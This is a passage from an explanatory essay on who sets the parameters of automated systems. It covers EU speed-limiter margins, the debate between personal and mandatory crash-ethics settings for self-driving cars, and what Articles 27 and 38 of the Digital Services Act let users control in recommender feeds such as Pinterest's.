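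Even the smaller margin remains controversial. According to Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*, Germany had made the 10 per cent cap a condition of its support, while Sweden wants no margin at all and France objects to speeding in towns. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December 2026 as a possible date for an EU vote. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Member states therefore choose the range of the setting collectively, and the pedestrians most exposed to the risk take part only through their governments.

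### Personal or mandatory ethics settings

Philosophers and lawyers have debated a more dramatic version of this question, in which an automated car can't avoid a crash and has to either endanger its passenger or swerve towards pedestrians. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose letting the passenger decide in advance by setting a knob. At one end the car favours other people, at the other it favours the passenger, and in the middle it gives everyone's life equal weight. The manufacturer only has to make the car follow the setting faithfully. The passenger makes the moral decision and can be held responsible for it, much as a human driver can.

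Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, reply that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off because each person chooses what is best for themselves. The following table illustrates this with invented figures for your own risk of death, in deaths per million people per year.

| Your car | Other cars minimise total harm | Other cars protect their owners |
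|---|---|---|
| Minimises total harm | 2 | 4 |
| Protects you | 1 | 3 |

You are safer in a car that protects you, whatever other people do. But if everyone chooses such a car, everyone faces a risk of 3 when they could all have faced a risk of 2. A mandatory setting that minimises total harm is therefore in each person's own interest, provided that it binds everybody.

The argument depends on this pattern in the figures. If cars that protect their owners hardly increased total deaths, a mandatory rule would achieve little. The argument also assumes that people care mainly about their own risk, but a parent might accept a higher total to protect a child in the back seat. A mandatory rule might also deter buyers. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found in surveys that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives,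 but preferred not to ride in one and were less willing to buy one if the law required that setting. If automated cars are safer overall, deterring buyers could cause more deaths than the rule prevents.

Crashes with such a clear choice are presumably rare, whereas a speed margin affects the risk to other people on every trip. Gogoll and Müller's reasoning arguably applies better to the margin. Each driver saves a few minutes by going faster and imposes most of the added danger on others, and a shared cap is a common solution. Contissa and colleagues have the stronger case for settings that mainly affect the passenger, such as how smoothly the car brakes.

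### What the Digital Services Act gives users

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, also covers settings for recommender systems, the software that selects which posts, videos or products people see. It applies whether or not a platform trains its recommender with reinforcement learning.

Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small firms, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options users have for changing those parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface that shows the content.

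Because of the word "any", Article 27 requires platforms only to disclose the options that exist and keep them accessible, not to create a slider. A platform with one fixed ranking can comply by explaining that ranking.

Article 38 does require an option, but only from very large platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed would qualify. Users can therefore refuse personalisation based on profiling, but the Act doesn't entitle them to choose the balance within a personalised feed.

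Pinterest counts as a very large platform, so under Article 38 a user in the EU can ask for a feed without profiling, which takes them out of the personalised system that managers adjust with α. Article 27 might require Pinterest to explain why saves count for more than impressions, but neither article lets a user change α or lets users vote on it as a group. Someone who wanted to spend less time on Pinterest couldn't express that even with full control of α, because neither objective represents it.
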